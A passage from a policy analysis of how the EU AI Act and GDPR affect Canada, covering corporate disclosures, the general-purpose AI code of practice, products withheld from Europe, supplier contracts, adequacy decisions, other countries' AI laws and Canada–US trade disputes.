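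Most companies in the sample also disclose few of the practices that the Act is meant to encourage, though some probably do more than they publish. Only 12.4 per cent report a policy requiring human oversight of AI systems. Of the 836 companies that report assessing the impact of AI in any way, about 240 report such a policy. Just 2.7 per cent of the sample, or about 80 companies, report a formal register of their AI models, and a company that doesn't know which models it uses will struggle to work out which of them the Act covers.

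According to Hajdari, companies that cite the Act tend to have a clear AI plan, board oversight and some openness about their data. Those outside the EU do better on these points than EU companies, but more EU companies offer AI literacy or reskilling programmes (49.4 per cent, against 40.6 per cent of the others). Even among the companies most engaged with the Act, fewer than one in four assess whether their AI could harm employees' rights.

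The Act probably does not explain all of the difference, because large companies publish more about everything. In the Foundation's data, 60 per cent of companies worth at least US$50 billion have an AI strategy, compared with 33 per cent of those worth less than US$2 billion, and 45 per cent of the companies worth at least US$50 billion are in North America. The non-EU companies that cite the Act may look better than their European counterparts mainly because many of them are very large American companies.

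A headquarters outside the EU doesn't mean that a company is free of the Act either. The introduction to Hajdari's article treats these companies as having no legal obligation to follow the Act, but the article later explains that it can bind them. Nagrath (2026) points out in *The EU AI Act's Costs to American Innovation* that American technology firms are the leading suppliers of AI models and systems to the EU. This concerns her because of compliance costs, but it is also a reason to think that many of the 34 American companies cite the Act because they have to follow it.

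That would be an example of the export route, and companies may not change anything for customers outside Europe. To find a de facto effect, researchers would have to ask each company whether it follows the Act for customers in Canada as well as in Europe, but the Foundation's results are for whole companies and are not broken down by market.

The comparison with other frameworks has the same problem. Among companies that name a framework, 53 per cent cite the EU AI Act, 12 per cent cite the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's risk management framework, and 10 per cent cite international AI standards. Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO take this as evidence that companies are much more likely to follow a framework when the law requires it. They are probably right, but that makes the finding weaker evidence that companies treat the Act as a model where no law requires it.

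### The code of practice for general-purpose models

Developers of general-purpose models have made more specific commitments. The Act's duties on these models are broad, so independent experts wrote a code that explains how to meet them. European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, published in July 2025, has three chapters:

- **Transparency** includes a standard form on which a developer records the information about its model that the Act requires.
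- **Copyright** sets out how a developer can meet the duty to have a policy on EU copyright law.
- **Safety and Security** describes how to manage the risks of the most advanced models, and matters only to the few companies whose models pose "systemic risk".

Signing the code is voluntary, but a company that refuses must show in some other way that it complies with the Act. The European Commission promised to focus its enforcement for signatories on whether they keep to the code, which gives them a clearer idea of what the regulator will ask for. Signing is therefore partly a choice of the most convenient way to obey the law, and is weak evidence of whether a company would have accepted the same duties without one.

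The European Commission lists 21 companies that have signed the whole code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Kroet (2025) counted 26 among the first to sign, in August 2025, and several small firms on an earlier list are no longer listed. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, so it has to show by other means that it meets the duties on transparency and copyright. Meta refused to sign. Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek, three of the main Chinese developers, had not signed either, according to the encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*.

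Cohere, a Toronto company that builds language models for businesses and governments, signed all three chapters. In July 2026, it also signed a separate EU code on marking AI-generated content, which helps companies comply with Article 50 of the Act. Cohere (2026) gave its reasons in the announcement, calling Europe a "critical market and strategic priority" and mentioning its many business and government customers there.

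This is a fairly pure example of the export route. Cohere, a Canadian developer, has accepted detailed European commitments on documentation, copyright and the marking of content, while Canada has no equivalent law. The safety commitments apply to Cohere only if one of its models counts as posing systemic risk. The company describes itself as a responsible developer "across Europe and around the world", but its announcement doesn't promise Canadian customers the same marking that it will provide in Europe.

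### Whether the code's commitments reach other markets

How much Canadians gain from the code depends on what each commitment requires a developer to do. Some commitments benefit Canadians unless the developer takes extra steps to exclude them. If a company tests a model for its ability to help with cyberattacks and then releases that model everywhere, it has tested the Canadian product too. Securing a model against theft also protects Canadians, because a thief who copied the model in one country could use it in any other.

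Copyright measures are more mixed, because some are easier to confine to Europe than others. A developer that leaves out material because a rightsholder has objected changes the training data, and therefore the model that everyone uses. A filter that stops the finished model from reproducing a song's lyrics is easier to confine to Europe. A complaints procedure for rightsholders is easier still, since the company can ask where the complainant lives.

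Under the transparency chapter, developers produce documentation, most of it for regulators and for companies that build products on the model. A Toronto software firm could benefit from this documentation, and the developer would have little reason to prepare a separate Canadian version. But the Act requires the developer to supply it only for the European market. The Toronto firm's customers might never see it.

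Published safety frameworks are the most visible sign of worldwide practice. In them, a developer explains which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. The frameworks generally cover a company's models wherever people use them, so Canadians can rely on them as much as Europeans can, though neither group has much legal basis for doing so. They are harder to credit to the EU, because Anthropic and OpenAI published their first frameworks in 2023 and Google followed in 2024, all before the code existed. California now also requires large developers to publish one.

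The code may still have changed what the frameworks contain or made companies more careful to follow them. Before the code, a developer that ignored its own framework risked embarrassment. If a developer now ignores commitments it made under the code, the Commission can consider that when enforcing the Act. Canadians may benefit from this even though no Canadian regulator has a comparable power.

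Signing the code is also an imperfect guide to how a company behaves. Hajdari reports the Foundation's view that Microsoft, Google, OpenAI and xAI aligned with parts of the code to keep access to the European market. Meta has the same interest in that market and the same legal duties but chose not to sign. Comparing what signatories and non-signatories release in Canada would be more informative than knowing which companies signed.

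### AI products withheld from Europe

Some companies have responded to EU law by giving Europeans a different product or none. In June 2026, for example, Apple announced that its new assistant, Siri AI, would not be available on iPhones and iPads in the EU at launch, and blamed the EU's Digital Markets Act (*Due to DMA, Siri AI delayed in EU for iOS 27*, 2026). The assistant can draw on a user's messages and photos and respond to what is on the screen.

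The law in question was the Digital Markets Act (DMA), a competition law separate from the EU AI Act. It requires gatekeepers, the owners of the largest digital platforms, to open parts of those platforms to rivals. Apple said European regulators would make it give any competing assistant direct access to private data and the power to control other apps. It offered to build an intermediary, the Trusted System Agent, through which rivals could reach the same features more safely, and to introduce it in the EU over 18 months. Apple said the Commission accepted none of its proposals. ABC News reported that the Commission blamed Apple for the delay (*Apple and Brussels blame each other for delaying European Union rollout*, 2026).

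iPhone in Canada's *Apple Confirms iOS 27 Release Date* (2026) reported that Siri AI would reach Canadians on 14 September as a test version in English, with French to follow in October but no support for Canadian French at launch. Apple was already restricting the assistant by language, so leaving out the EU meant adding one more restriction. 9to5Mac explained that someone in the EU would be able to use Siri AI on a Mac but not on an iPhone, because the gatekeeper requirements that apply to iPhones do not cover Macs.

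An assistant of this kind is therefore a highly divisible product. Bloomberg's *Apple Delays Siri AI in EU, Says Regulators Won’t Engage* (2026) describes Apple's proposed solution as specific to the EU, so it would have been divisible too. If the Commission had accepted it, Europeans would have had Siri AI with access for rival assistants, while Canadians could still have had Siri AI without that access. Whether or not the Commission accepted the proposal, a Canadian developer of a competing assistant would have gained no new rights on Canadian iPhones.

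The law may not have been the only reason for the delay. The German technology blog mobiFlip argued on 2 November, in *Apple und Siri AI in der EU* (2026), that Apple could have offered a reduced version in Europe and had probably blamed the EU for an unfinished product. It guessed that the assistant would reach European iPhones in spring 2027, after signs that talks with the Commission were going better. Apple had also delayed an earlier set of AI features in Europe, according to The Next Web's *For the second time, Apple Intelligence is delayed in Europe* (2026). A delay that Apple blames on EU law may partly reflect its ordinary schedule for new languages and regions.

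Companies can also withhold models. The FII Institute, a Saudi-based foundation critical of the Act, says the largest provider of open-source models held back releases in the EU in 2024 and 2025 because it feared regulatory risk. The description fits Meta, whose licences for several Llama models that handle images as well as text gave no rights to companies based in the EU. Canadian developers could download the same models.

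This case complicates the prediction that rules on models will spread because training two versions is expensive. Meta avoided training a European version by changing a licence, which costs almost nothing, and gave up whatever it would have gained from European developers. That loss may be small for an open model that people download for free, but a company such as OpenAI, with millions of paying customers in Europe, would lose far more. The expense of training a second model therefore encourages a company to use one version everywhere only if it has decided to stay in the European market.

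The FII Institute also cites a survey of more than 1,000 technology firms, in which nearly 60 per cent of developers in the EU and the UK reported delayed launches and a third said they had removed features to comply with regulation. These are self-reports from companies, many of which dislike the rules. The percentages also don't show whether developers removed features only for European customers or for everyone. Removing them for everyone would be regulatory spillover, since Canadians would lose the features too, and some Canadians would not welcome that.

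Products withheld from Europe are also easier to find than products changed everywhere because of a European rule. Apple issued a press release when it left Europe out, and journalists on both sides of the Atlantic covered it. A company that changes its product for everyone may have nothing to announce. A list of AI products missing from Europe therefore exaggerates how often companies divide their markets.

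A company can also sell different versions of a product in different markets while keeping one internal process. *Is the EU AI Act reviving the Brussels Effect?*, an opinion article in The Brussels Times, argues that separate systems of AI governance for different markets may prove too complex, risky and inefficient for global companies, but acknowledges that some American firms have redesigned only their European services. A company might, for example, assess the risks of every product in the same way but switch on a safeguard only where the law requires it. Canadians would then benefit from the assessment but might not get the safeguard.

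### How duties reach small suppliers through contracts

A small Canadian firm that sells nothing in Europe may still have to deal with the Act because of a customer. Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO observe that companies in supply chains linked to the EU often meet the Act's requirements from the start, to avoid expensive changes later. In an article mostly sceptical about the Act's influence, the think tank CEPA raised the possibility that a few technology giants will decide to build everything to EU specifications, in which case their suppliers would inherit those requirements by default.

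Under Article 25 of the Act, the provider of a high-risk system must have a written agreement with any company that supplies a component, tool or service for it. The agreement must specify the information, technical access and other help that the provider needs to comply. Suppliers that make tools other than general-purpose models publicly available under an open-source licence are exempt. This duty is part of the rules for high-risk systems, so many of these agreements have probably not been made yet.

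Suppose a Halifax firm with 12 employees makes software that extracts skills and work history from CVs. It licenses the software to a Boston company, which builds it into a hiring system and sells that system to employers in the Netherlands. The Boston company is the provider of a high-risk system, so it needs to know what data the Halifax firm used, how accurate the software is for different groups of applicants, and when the next update will change the results. It will probably ask for all of this in the contract, along with help if a European regulator asks questions.

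The Halifax firm must then decide what to do for its other customers. If it has tested its software for errors that disadvantage older applicants, for example, it can give a Canadian employer the results at no extra cost. If it corrects such an error, it will probably do so in every copy. But answering questions within two days, or warning of every update a month ahead, takes staff time for each customer, so the firm may promise these services only to its Boston customer. European duties can thus reach a Canadian firm through a contract with an American company, but the firm may extend only some of them to its other customers, much as a company selling directly in Europe does.

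Contracts can also expose a small firm to larger liabilities than the Act does. The Act's lower ceilings on fines for small companies don't apply to an indemnity, which is a promise to cover the customer's losses. If the Boston company loses its Dutch clients because of a fault in the Halifax software, its claim against the Halifax firm could be larger than any fine a regulator could impose on a firm of 12 people. The size of that risk depends on how well the Halifax firm negotiates, and a small supplier usually has less bargaining power than its customer.

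European governments may add their own conditions when they buy technology. King & Spalding highlights a Commission report recommending that public administrations use procurement to strengthen European suppliers of government technology. The report treats reliance on non-EU technology as a risk to Europe's control over its own decisions. A Canadian firm that meets every requirement of the Act could still lose a contract with a European ministry because of where it is based.

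Large companies may not pass their duties on to suppliers systematically. Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO found that weak policies and contracts for sharing data with outside AI providers leave gaps in oversight along supply chains. A customer without a register of its own models may not know that one of them contains software from Halifax, and then it won't send the supplier a questionnaire, however much the Act requires of the customer.

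## Which countries rewrote their own laws

A European safeguard that reaches a Canadian firm through a customer's contract lasts only as long as the contract, but if Parliament enacts the same safeguard, it binds every firm the statute covers until Parliament amends or repeals it. The adoption of foreign rules in domestic law is called the de jure effect. Statutes are the natural evidence for it because they are public and fairly easy to compare, although a resemblance between two laws doesn't prove that one came from the other. Privacy law provides the strongest precedent, partly because the EU offered other countries something in return for adopting similar rules.

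### What an adequacy decision is worth

European law restricts the export of personal data. The 1995 Data Protection Directive, which preceded the GDPR, generally allowed companies to send data outside the EU only if the receiving country ensured an adequate level of protection. An adequacy decision is the European Commission's finding that a country meets this standard. Once a decision is in force, a company in the EU can send personal data to that country without arranging extra safeguards.

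Under the GDPR, the Commission studies the country's privacy law, its regulators, the remedies open to individuals and the government's access to data. The protection must be "essentially equivalent" to the EU's, but the foreign law doesn't have to repeat the GDPR's wording. The Commission then gets an opinion from the EU's data protection authorities and needs the approval of a committee of member states. It must review each decision at least every four years and can suspend or repeal it.

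Suppose a hotel group in Dublin uses a Halifax firm to manage its bookings. With an adequacy decision, the group can simply send the firm its guests' records. Without one, the two companies would normally need standard contractual clauses, terms the Commission has approved in advance, and would have to check whether Canadian law lets the firm comply with them. A multinational can adopt binding corporate rules for its whole group, but a regulator has to approve them, which can take years. American companies have lost their equivalent of an adequacy decision twice, when the EU's Court of Justice struck down the Safe Harbor agreement in 2015 and its successor, Privacy Shield, in 2020.

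Countries that obtained adequacy increased their digital trade by up to 14 per cent, according to a study cited in *How the Brussels Effect Hinders Innovation in the Global South*, a January 2026 paper from the Center for Data Innovation at ITIF, a Washington think tank. Losing adequacy might reduce digital trade by less than that, since companies could fall back on contracts, and the burden would probably be heaviest for small firms without lawyers. Even with adequacy, Canadian firms that serve Europeans must still comply with the GDPR itself.

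### Canada's decision and its limits

Parliament passed PIPEDA, the federal private-sector privacy law, in April 2000, about 18 months after the deadline for member states to apply the directive. The directive probably influenced the law's timing more than its content. Canada had adhered to the OECD's privacy guidelines in 1984, and PIPEDA's principles came from a code that the Canadian Standards Association published in 1996. After the adequacy decision, the Government of Canada (2002) presented it as good news for electronic commerce and credited the two sides' "similar approach".

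The European Commission's *Commission Decision of 20 December 2001* (2002) covers transfers only to Canadian recipients that are subject to PIPEDA. There were few of these at first, because in 2001 the Act applied mainly to federally regulated businesses, such as banks, airlines and telecommunications companies, and to organisations that disclosed personal information across a provincial or national border for payment. It began to cover health information in 2002 and commercial activity generally in 2004.

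PIPEDA still did not cover government bodies, most charitable work, or most employee records in provincially regulated industries. A German company can therefore rely on the decision when it sends customer orders to a Calgary manufacturer, but generally not when it sends personnel files. If a province has a substantially similar privacy law, the federal cabinet can exempt organisations from PIPEDA for their activities within that province. PIPEDA still applies to data that crosses a provincial or national border, so the decision still covers data arriving from Europe.

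European authorities can still suspend transfers to a particular Canadian recipient if a Canadian authority has found it in breach. They can also do so if a breach is likely, the Canadian authority isn't dealing with it, and people face an imminent risk of grave harm. If a Canadian regulator fails to do its job, the Commission can propose to narrow, suspend or repeal the whole decision.

The GDPR kept existing adequacy decisions in force until the Commission reviewed them. On 15 January 2024, the Commission concluded that Canada and ten other countries or territories still provided adequate protection. PIPEDA was still unreformed because Bill C-27 was stuck in committee, and the law firm McMillan's bulletin *Privacy on Ice* (2024) noted this contrast in its title. Klein (2024), in *Notes from the IAPP Canada Managing Director*, called the result practical but expressed some surprise that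 PIPEDA had passed the review in its current state.

Swift's *The GDPR at five* reported in 2023 that Canadian lawmakers were considering new legislation partly to harmonise with the GDPR and keep adequacy. Canada's Privacy Commissioner, Philippe Dufresne, was then campaigning for the law to treat privacy as a fundamental right, as Europe does, and the privacy bill now before Parliament would do so. But the fear of losing adequacy wasn't enough to get either of the two earlier bills passed. The 2024 renewal made this argument for reform less urgent, though supporters can still point to the next review.

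### Counting GDPR-like laws

Most published totals count privacy laws of every kind. Graham Greenleaf, an Australian law professor who has surveyed these laws since 2011, found that 172 countries had a national law by March 2025 (*172 Countries with Data Privacy Laws*, 2025). He calculates that countries have passed an average of 3.3 a year since Sweden's in 1973, and 5.4 a year since 2020. His total includes PIPEDA, which became law 16 years before the GDPR.

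The number of laws the GDPR influenced is smaller and depends more on judgement. Greenleaf told Swift in 2023 that 42 countries had passed laws since 2017, almost all of them outside Europe and strongly influenced by the GDPR. He reached a maximum of 67 by adding countries that had passed or revised laws shortly before 2018 with features from the coming regulation, such as the right to move one's data to another service. He warned that what they borrowed "varies a great deal". A year earlier, Siegmann and Anderljung had credited the GDPR with a de jure effect in "more than five countries". They were probably counting laws that existed because of the GDPR, a stricter test than resemblance.

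Totals also depend on what counts as a country. Apacible-Bernardo and Bushey's *Data protection and privacy laws now in effect in 144 countries* reports the total from a late 2024 update of the directory kept by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Simpson's *Notes on the updated Global Privacy Law and DPA Directory* describes a later version, which lists laws in 179 of 240 "jurisdictions". At the recent rate in Greenleaf's count, 35 new laws would take more than six years, so most of the increase presumably comes from counting differently.

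None of these totals measures enforcement. According to CEPA's map of GDPR-style laws, Egypt passed its law in 2020 but lacks a regulator to apply it, and Indonesia's 2022 law still had no supervisory body in mid-2025. The totals will also miss more of the spread in future, because they don't count revisions to existing laws. Greenleaf (2025), in *Global data privacy laws 2025*, concluded for the first time that revisions of old laws now matter more than new ones. South Korea rewrote its privacy law in 2020 and then obtained adequacy, but the number of countries with a law stayed the same. Canada will likewise count as one country whether or not its current bill passes.

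### AI laws as they stood in 2026

No comparable wave of legislation has followed the EU AI Act. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed comparison. The researchers searched laws, guidance, strategies and bills in the EU and 19 countries, up to 30 July 2026, and found 382 provisions relevant to general-purpose AI. Only 22 per cent were in binding law. The table draws mainly on their work and on an earlier survey by CEPA. Vietnam, which wasn't in their sample, passed its AI law in December 2025.

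| Country | Status in 2026 | Overlap with the EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| South Korea | In force since January | Duties for "high-impact" uses and the largest models; no banned uses |
| Vietnam | In force since March | Risk tiers and some prohibited uses |
| Japan | Law promoting AI, passed in 2025; guidelines for business | No risk tiers, bans or binding duties on models |
| Brazil | Senate passed a bill in 2024; still in committee in the lower house in July | Risk tiers, bans and duties on providers |
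| Chile | Bill before Congress since 2024; new government doesn't support it | Risk tiers, bans and mandatory evaluation |
| Kenya and Nigeria | Bills not passed | Mandatory duties on providers; accredited auditors |
| Peru | Two AI laws passed | Risk-based approach and some bans; no duty to evaluate general-purpose models |
| United Kingdom | No general law | Guidance for each sector; a state institute tests models by agreement |
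| Australia | Government dropped its plan for mandatory guardrails in December 2025 | Mostly guidance; binding online safety rules cover some AI services |
| Switzerland | Targeted changes to existing laws | No general AI statute |
| Norway | Bringing the EU Act into national law | The Act itself |
| South Africa | Government withdrew its draft AI policy in April | None |

Among countries that had a free choice, South Korea comes closest to adopting the EU's approach. Norway had less choice because it belongs to the European Economic Area, which adopts much of the EU's single-market law. *Global AI Governance Overview* (2025) calls Korea the first jurisdiction outside the EU to enact a comprehensive AI law. The Act's "high-impact" category resembles the EU's "high-risk" one. Schwab and colleagues also found that only the EU and Korea bring a model under their rules through a measure of capability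 or a formal decision by an official body. Other jurisdictions cover a model if it fits a written description.

The Korean Act also differs clearly from the EU's. According to *Co-design for Trustworthy AI* (2026), Korean legislators merged 19 bills into the Act and included no category of "unacceptable risk", so it bans no uses of AI. Its computing threshold for the largest models is ten times the EU's and matches California's. CEPA says developers don't need a third-party audit or a lengthy technical file before launch, and most supervision happens once a system is on the market. Schwab and colleagues say in their abstract that no jurisdiction outside the EU obliges developers to test their models, but in their findings they cite Article 30 of the Korean Act as such a duty. CEPA describes outside certification under the Act as optional.

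Japan's 2025 AI law promotes AI research and use, and sets no penalties for companies. The AI Guidelines for Business set out more detailed expectations, but *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026) classes them as guidance, not binding law. Companies may still treat them as binding. A Japanese expert told Schwab and colleagues that companies understand ministry guidance to mean "obey".

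Chile attempted the most direct copy of the EU AI Act. One expert described the government's revised bill as closely modelled on the Act, and said academics, companies and civil society groups had all opposed it at public hearings. The administration that took office in March 2026 hasn't backed it. Brazil's bill has advanced further but has lost some of its provisions for high-risk systems under pressure from industry. Brazil has meanwhile adopted binding rules on particular uses of AI, such as by courts and in election campaigns. In 2024 the British government promised a law on the most powerful models, but none had passed when Schwab and colleagues finished their search.

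Legislators who borrowed from the EU mostly took the idea of high-risk uses. Schwab and colleagues found that no other jurisdiction had adopted the EU's category of general-purpose AI models by name, and only Korea had enacted duties on developers close to the EU's. The comparison is somewhat biased because the researchers built their framework partly from the EU Act, so it may understate how much a country with a different approach regulates. They also coded what documents require, not what regulators or companies do.

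The study describes Canada as having built the capacity to test models without requiring anyone to submit to testing. Its AI Safety Institute has since become the Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science institute. A Canadian expert told the researchers that the government's interest in commercialising AI made a general law unlikely. The expert also thought the voluntary code mattered little because major frontier developers hadn't signed it.

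### Why the AI Act has had fewer imitators

Unlike EU privacy law, the AI Act has no equivalent of adequacy. If Brazil passed an exact copy of the Act, a Brazilian company would still have to meet the EU's requirements for every system it sold in the EU. Article 39 allows the EU to authorise foreign bodies to carry out conformity assessments, under an agreement with their country. This could save a Canadian exporter from hiring a European assessor, but it doesn't depend on Canada having its own AI law.

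Some governments may also get part of the benefit without legislating. Expert reviewers told Schwab and colleagues that Switzerland's lack of general-purpose AI rules reflects its reliance on the EU Act's reach abroad. Swiss exporters have to comply anyway, and Swiss customers may receive products built to European rules. Copying the Act's duties on developers into Swiss law would add little unless a Swiss regulator could enforce them against American companies. The de facto effect can therefore reduce demand for domestic legislation, and Canada's government has similar reasons to wait.

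The Act is also hard to use on its own. The Elcano Royal Institute's *Risk without borders* compared it with nine possible malicious uses of AI. The Act dealt extensively with only one, state surveillance and oppression. It covered four others partly or indirectly, including fraud and cyberattacks, and did not directly cover the remaining four, including bioweapons and autonomous weapons. European legislators had left many of these dangers to other EU laws and to criminal law. That makes sense in Europe, but a country that copied only the AI Act would also copy its gaps. The 2026 amendments have since narrowed one of these gaps by banning AI that makes abusive sexual images.

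Those amendments also postponed the Act's main duties, which gave other legislators a reason to hold back. A government that had copied the original timetable would have had to either amend its new law or enforce rules that the EU had postponed. Crum reports that the Commission was already considering a pause in 2025, under pressure from the United States and from European companies and politicians. CEPA's *The Washington Effect* asked whether American deregulation was now influencing Brussels. US pressure can also discourage copying by a country that depends on the American market, as Canada does.

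It's still early, however, and privacy laws took decades to spread. Sweden passed its law in 1973, 45 years before the GDPR applied, and by 2011 only 76 countries had followed. Governments had agreed on privacy principles in international guidelines and treaties long before most of them legislated. They had no comparable consensus on AI when the EU adopted the AI Act in 2024. CEPA suggests that a serious accident could lead legislators to look for a ready-made text, and the EU's would be the most complete one available.

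### Copying and parallel invention

Two governments with the same problem may write similar rules without either copying the other. In Chile, for example, chatbots on commercial websites now identify themselves as AI, as the EU Act requires in Europe. An expert told Schwab and colleagues that this followed a recommendation from the country's consumer protection agency, and that companies resisted it at first. The agency may have known about the European rule, but it could easily have reached the same idea from ordinary consumer law, since customers can be misled about whom they are talking to.

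Much of the AI governance in the study originated locally in this way. Nearly four in five of the institutions involved existed before they took on AI. Bank supervisors in the United Arab Emirates and South Korea, for example, added AI to the advice they already gave the firms they supervise. Such rules may resemble European ones because banks everywhere face similar risks.

A feature that a country was unlikely to invent on its own is better evidence of copying, as is a statement from the people who wrote the law. Albania's 2024 privacy law states that it is aligned with the GDPR. Korea's combination of a computing threshold and official designation looks like borrowing from the EU's rules on general-purpose models, although the threshold itself suggests borrowing from the United States. A risk-based approach is weaker evidence, because regulators of medicines and aircraft were sorting products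 by risk long before the EU regulated AI.

Countries can also adopt EU-influenced standards indirectly, through international agreements. Greenleaf, in *EU AI Act*, treats this as a separate kind of Brussels effect. Switzerland intends to implement the Council of Europe's AI convention, which the EU helped negotiate, by adjusting its existing laws. But the convention takes its definition of an AI system from the OECD, so the EU is not its only source. Even a close resemblance to EU law may not mean much in practice. *From Brussels Effect to Gravity Assists* (2023) raises the possibility that the similarity between China's privacy law and the GDPR is a Brussels effect only "on paper".

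### Whether the EU coerces other governments

ITIF calls the spread of EU digital law "regulatory imperialism". Its main evidence is the adequacy system, in which the Commission alone decides which countries qualify, and countries that need European data have to satisfy it without any vote on the rules. Of the 16 adequacy decisions ITIF counted, only those for Argentina and Uruguay went to countries in the Global South. India, Kenya, Brazil and South Africa had all adopted GDPR-style laws without receiving adequacy. ITIF objects particularly to what happened in Kenya, where the EU supported the privacy bill and later presented it as a model. Kenya's regulator then reported that it lacked 76 per cent of the resources it needed.

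The concern about capacity is well founded, and it is shared by people who do not oppose regulation. *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (2026) collects similar criticism from researchers who worry that European rules fit poorly with other countries' economies, social norms and ability to enforce them. Some South African civil society groups have also warned against following European digital rules uncritically.

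ITIF's economic evidence is less convincing. ITIF says restrictions on data flows reduced South Africa's gross output by 9.1 per cent between 2013 and 2018. But the GDPR applied for only the last seven months of that period, and South Africa's own privacy law didn't become fully enforceable until 2021, so the figure can't show what a GDPR-style law cost the country. Brazil is also a weak example of a country going unrewarded, because the Commission had published a draft adequacy decision in its favour in September 2025.

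The usual reply is that governments copy foreign laws for their own reasons. Siegmann and Anderljung concluded that other countries adopted privacy laws similar to the EU's mostly because they found its blueprint appealing. In Brazil, Rafael Zanatta, who directs the think tank Data Privacy Brasil, told Swift that supporters of a privacy law took advantage of the Cambridge Analytica scandal and an outgoing president's willingness to sign. They also needed Brazil to lose to Belgium in the 2018 World Cup, he said, because a win would have brought a national holiday and delayed the vote. Their effort followed years of exchange between legal scholars in Brazil, Portugal and Spain. The GDPR contributed by serving as a model and giving momentum to people who already wanted a law.

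Governments can want a law and also feel pressure to pass one. CEPA attributes the spread of GDPR-style laws to both shared concerns and the wish to keep data flowing. Japan, for example, adopted supplementary rules to obtain an adequacy decision from the European Commission. The rules give extra protection to personal data received from the EU, and the Commission accepted them without requiring Japan to change its law for everyone else.

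Canada kept its adequacy status for more than two decades with a largely unreformed law, which is hard to reconcile with strict coercion. ITIF could answer that the Commission is more lenient with rich trading partners than with Kenya, and the list of adequate countries gives some support for this. The record on AI fits a narrower version of ITIF's charge, that the EU's leverage over foreign legislators comes mainly from its control of data flows. The AI Act offers no such reward, so Chile's legislators have been able to leave a close copy of it in committee for two years without reducing the country's access to the European market.

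## Trade figures and trade disputes

The volume of trade can't by itself determine whose AI rules govern Canadian exporters. Canadians sell more to Americans than to the rest of the world combined, so if market access gives a government influence over its trading partners, the United States should have far more influence over Canada than the EU has. Yet the most detailed AI rules that Canadian exporters face come from the EU.

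### Services trade with the United States and the EU

AI usually crosses borders as a service, such as a software subscription. In December 2025, Canada exported C$20.2 billion of services and imported C$19.4 billion, according to Statistics Canada's *Canadian international trade in services, December 2025* (2026). Reevely (2026) reported in *Canada’s trade deficit grew in 2025 while dealings with the U.S. shrank* that Canada had a services surplus of C$4.4 billion for the whole year. The balance was still small in July 2026, when Investment Executive's *Merchandise trade deficit narrows, services trade surplus grows* put the monthly surplus at C$0.5 billion.

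These totals include tourism and freight. Statistics Canada (2025) estimated that Canadian companies digitally delivered C$70.3 billion of commercial services to foreign customers in 2023, or 52 per cent of all commercial services exports. Large firms' digital exports rose 20.1 per cent that year, while those of small and medium-sized firms fell 7.6 per cent.

The Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada, a think tank, gives a much higher figure of US$84 billion for 2024. One year's growth can't explain the gap. The foundation probably counts services that companies could deliver digitally, whether or not they did. It also found that exports of computer services, the category closest to AI, had grown by over 400 per cent since 2005.

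The United States is the main customer for all of this, though its lead is smaller in services than in goods. The last column below is what remains after subtracting the American share and, for AI, the Indo-Pacific share. The EU accounts for only part of that remainder, which also includes the United Kingdom and other countries.

| Canadian exports | Share going to the United States | Upper limit for the EU |
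|---|---|---|
| Goods, 2025 | 72% | 28% |
| All services | Just over half | Just under half |
| AI, on one estimate | 61% | 34% |

The goods figure comes from Grainews' *Canada’s global trade gap narrows; U.S.-bound exports hit new low* (2026), which also gives the previous year's share as 76 per cent. The services figure comes from the Canada Caribbean Institute's *Services on the Rise* (2026). The Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada found that 61 per cent of AI exports went to the United States and 5 per cent to the Indo-Pacific. American customers accounted for 74.2 per cent of the increase in commercial services exports between 2022 and 2023.

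Statistics Canada's *Annual international trade in services, 2024* ranks the United Kingdom, at C$12.4 billion, as the second-largest source of Canada's services imports, after the United States. No single EU country therefore supplied more than the United Kingdom, although the EU as a whole may have.

None of these official figures is specific to AI. If the Calgary hiring-software firm sells a subscription in Stuttgart, the sale probably counts as a computer service, whether the software uses a neural network or a list of keywords. A hospital scanner with built-in AI counts as a good. The foundation's estimate for AI seems to be based on industries that use AI intensively, which also sell much that isn't AI.

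Trade statistics leave out free products. When the student in Halifax uses a free chatbot, nobody pays, so no import appears. The statistics also record where the seller is based, so if an American company supplies Canadians through its Irish subsidiary, the payment counts as an import from Ireland. The policy centre of CSA Group, a standards body, argued in a report covered by The Logic (2025) that traditional statistics miss digital flows and overstate Canada's trade with the United States by counting goods more than once as they cross the border during production.

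One German client is enough to bring the Calgary firm under the EU AI Act, so better data would not settle whose rules a firm has to follow. Trade shares matter more for whether a firm also follows European rules when serving its other customers. A Canadian firm that sells mostly to Americans has less reason to do so.

### The withdrawal of the digital services tax

The EU puts pressure mostly on individual companies, which have to comply to keep their European customers. Compliance can be expensive, as Chen, Frey and Presidente found for firms exposed to the GDPR, but the EU doesn't put tariffs on Canadian goods over the country's lack of an AI law. The United States has used its market to pressure the Canadian government directly.

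Canada's digital services tax, enacted in June 2024, was a 3 per cent tax on revenue earned from Canadian users through online marketplaces, advertising, social media and sales of user data. It applied to companies with worldwide revenue of at least €750 million, and only to Canadian digital revenue above C$20 million a year. Most of the companies it affected were American. The first payments were due on 30 June 2025 and covered revenue going back to 2022.

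The US government first objected through the Canada–United States–Mexico Agreement (CUSMA), requesting formal consultations in August 2024. The consultations could have led to a panel of trade experts, but the dispute never reached one. On 27 June 2025, President Donald Trump said he was ending all trade talks with Canada because of the tax. Two days later, and one day before the first payments were due, the Canadian government announced that it would rescind the tax so that talks could resume.

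Canadian business groups had also opposed the tax, and its retroactive element was hard to defend. But the government had kept it through a year of this criticism, then dropped it within two days of the president's announcement. It got little in return, and on 1 August Trump raised the tariff on many Canadian goods from 25 to 35 per cent.

Other digital laws have drawn similar complaints. The Online Streaming Act lets Canada's broadcasting regulator make foreign streaming services contribute to Canadian programming. The Online News Act requires the largest platforms to compensate news publishers whose work they carry. In December 2025, the US Trade Representative, Jamieson Greer, listed both among the issues he wanted Canada to address before the CUSMA review.

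The United States has threatened other countries too. In August 2025, Trump threatened to impose new tariffs on countries with digital taxes or regulations and to restrict exports of American technology and chips to them. The EU can resist such threats more easily than Canada because it sells a much smaller share of its exports to the United States, but American pressure was one reason the Commission considered pausing parts of the AI Act.

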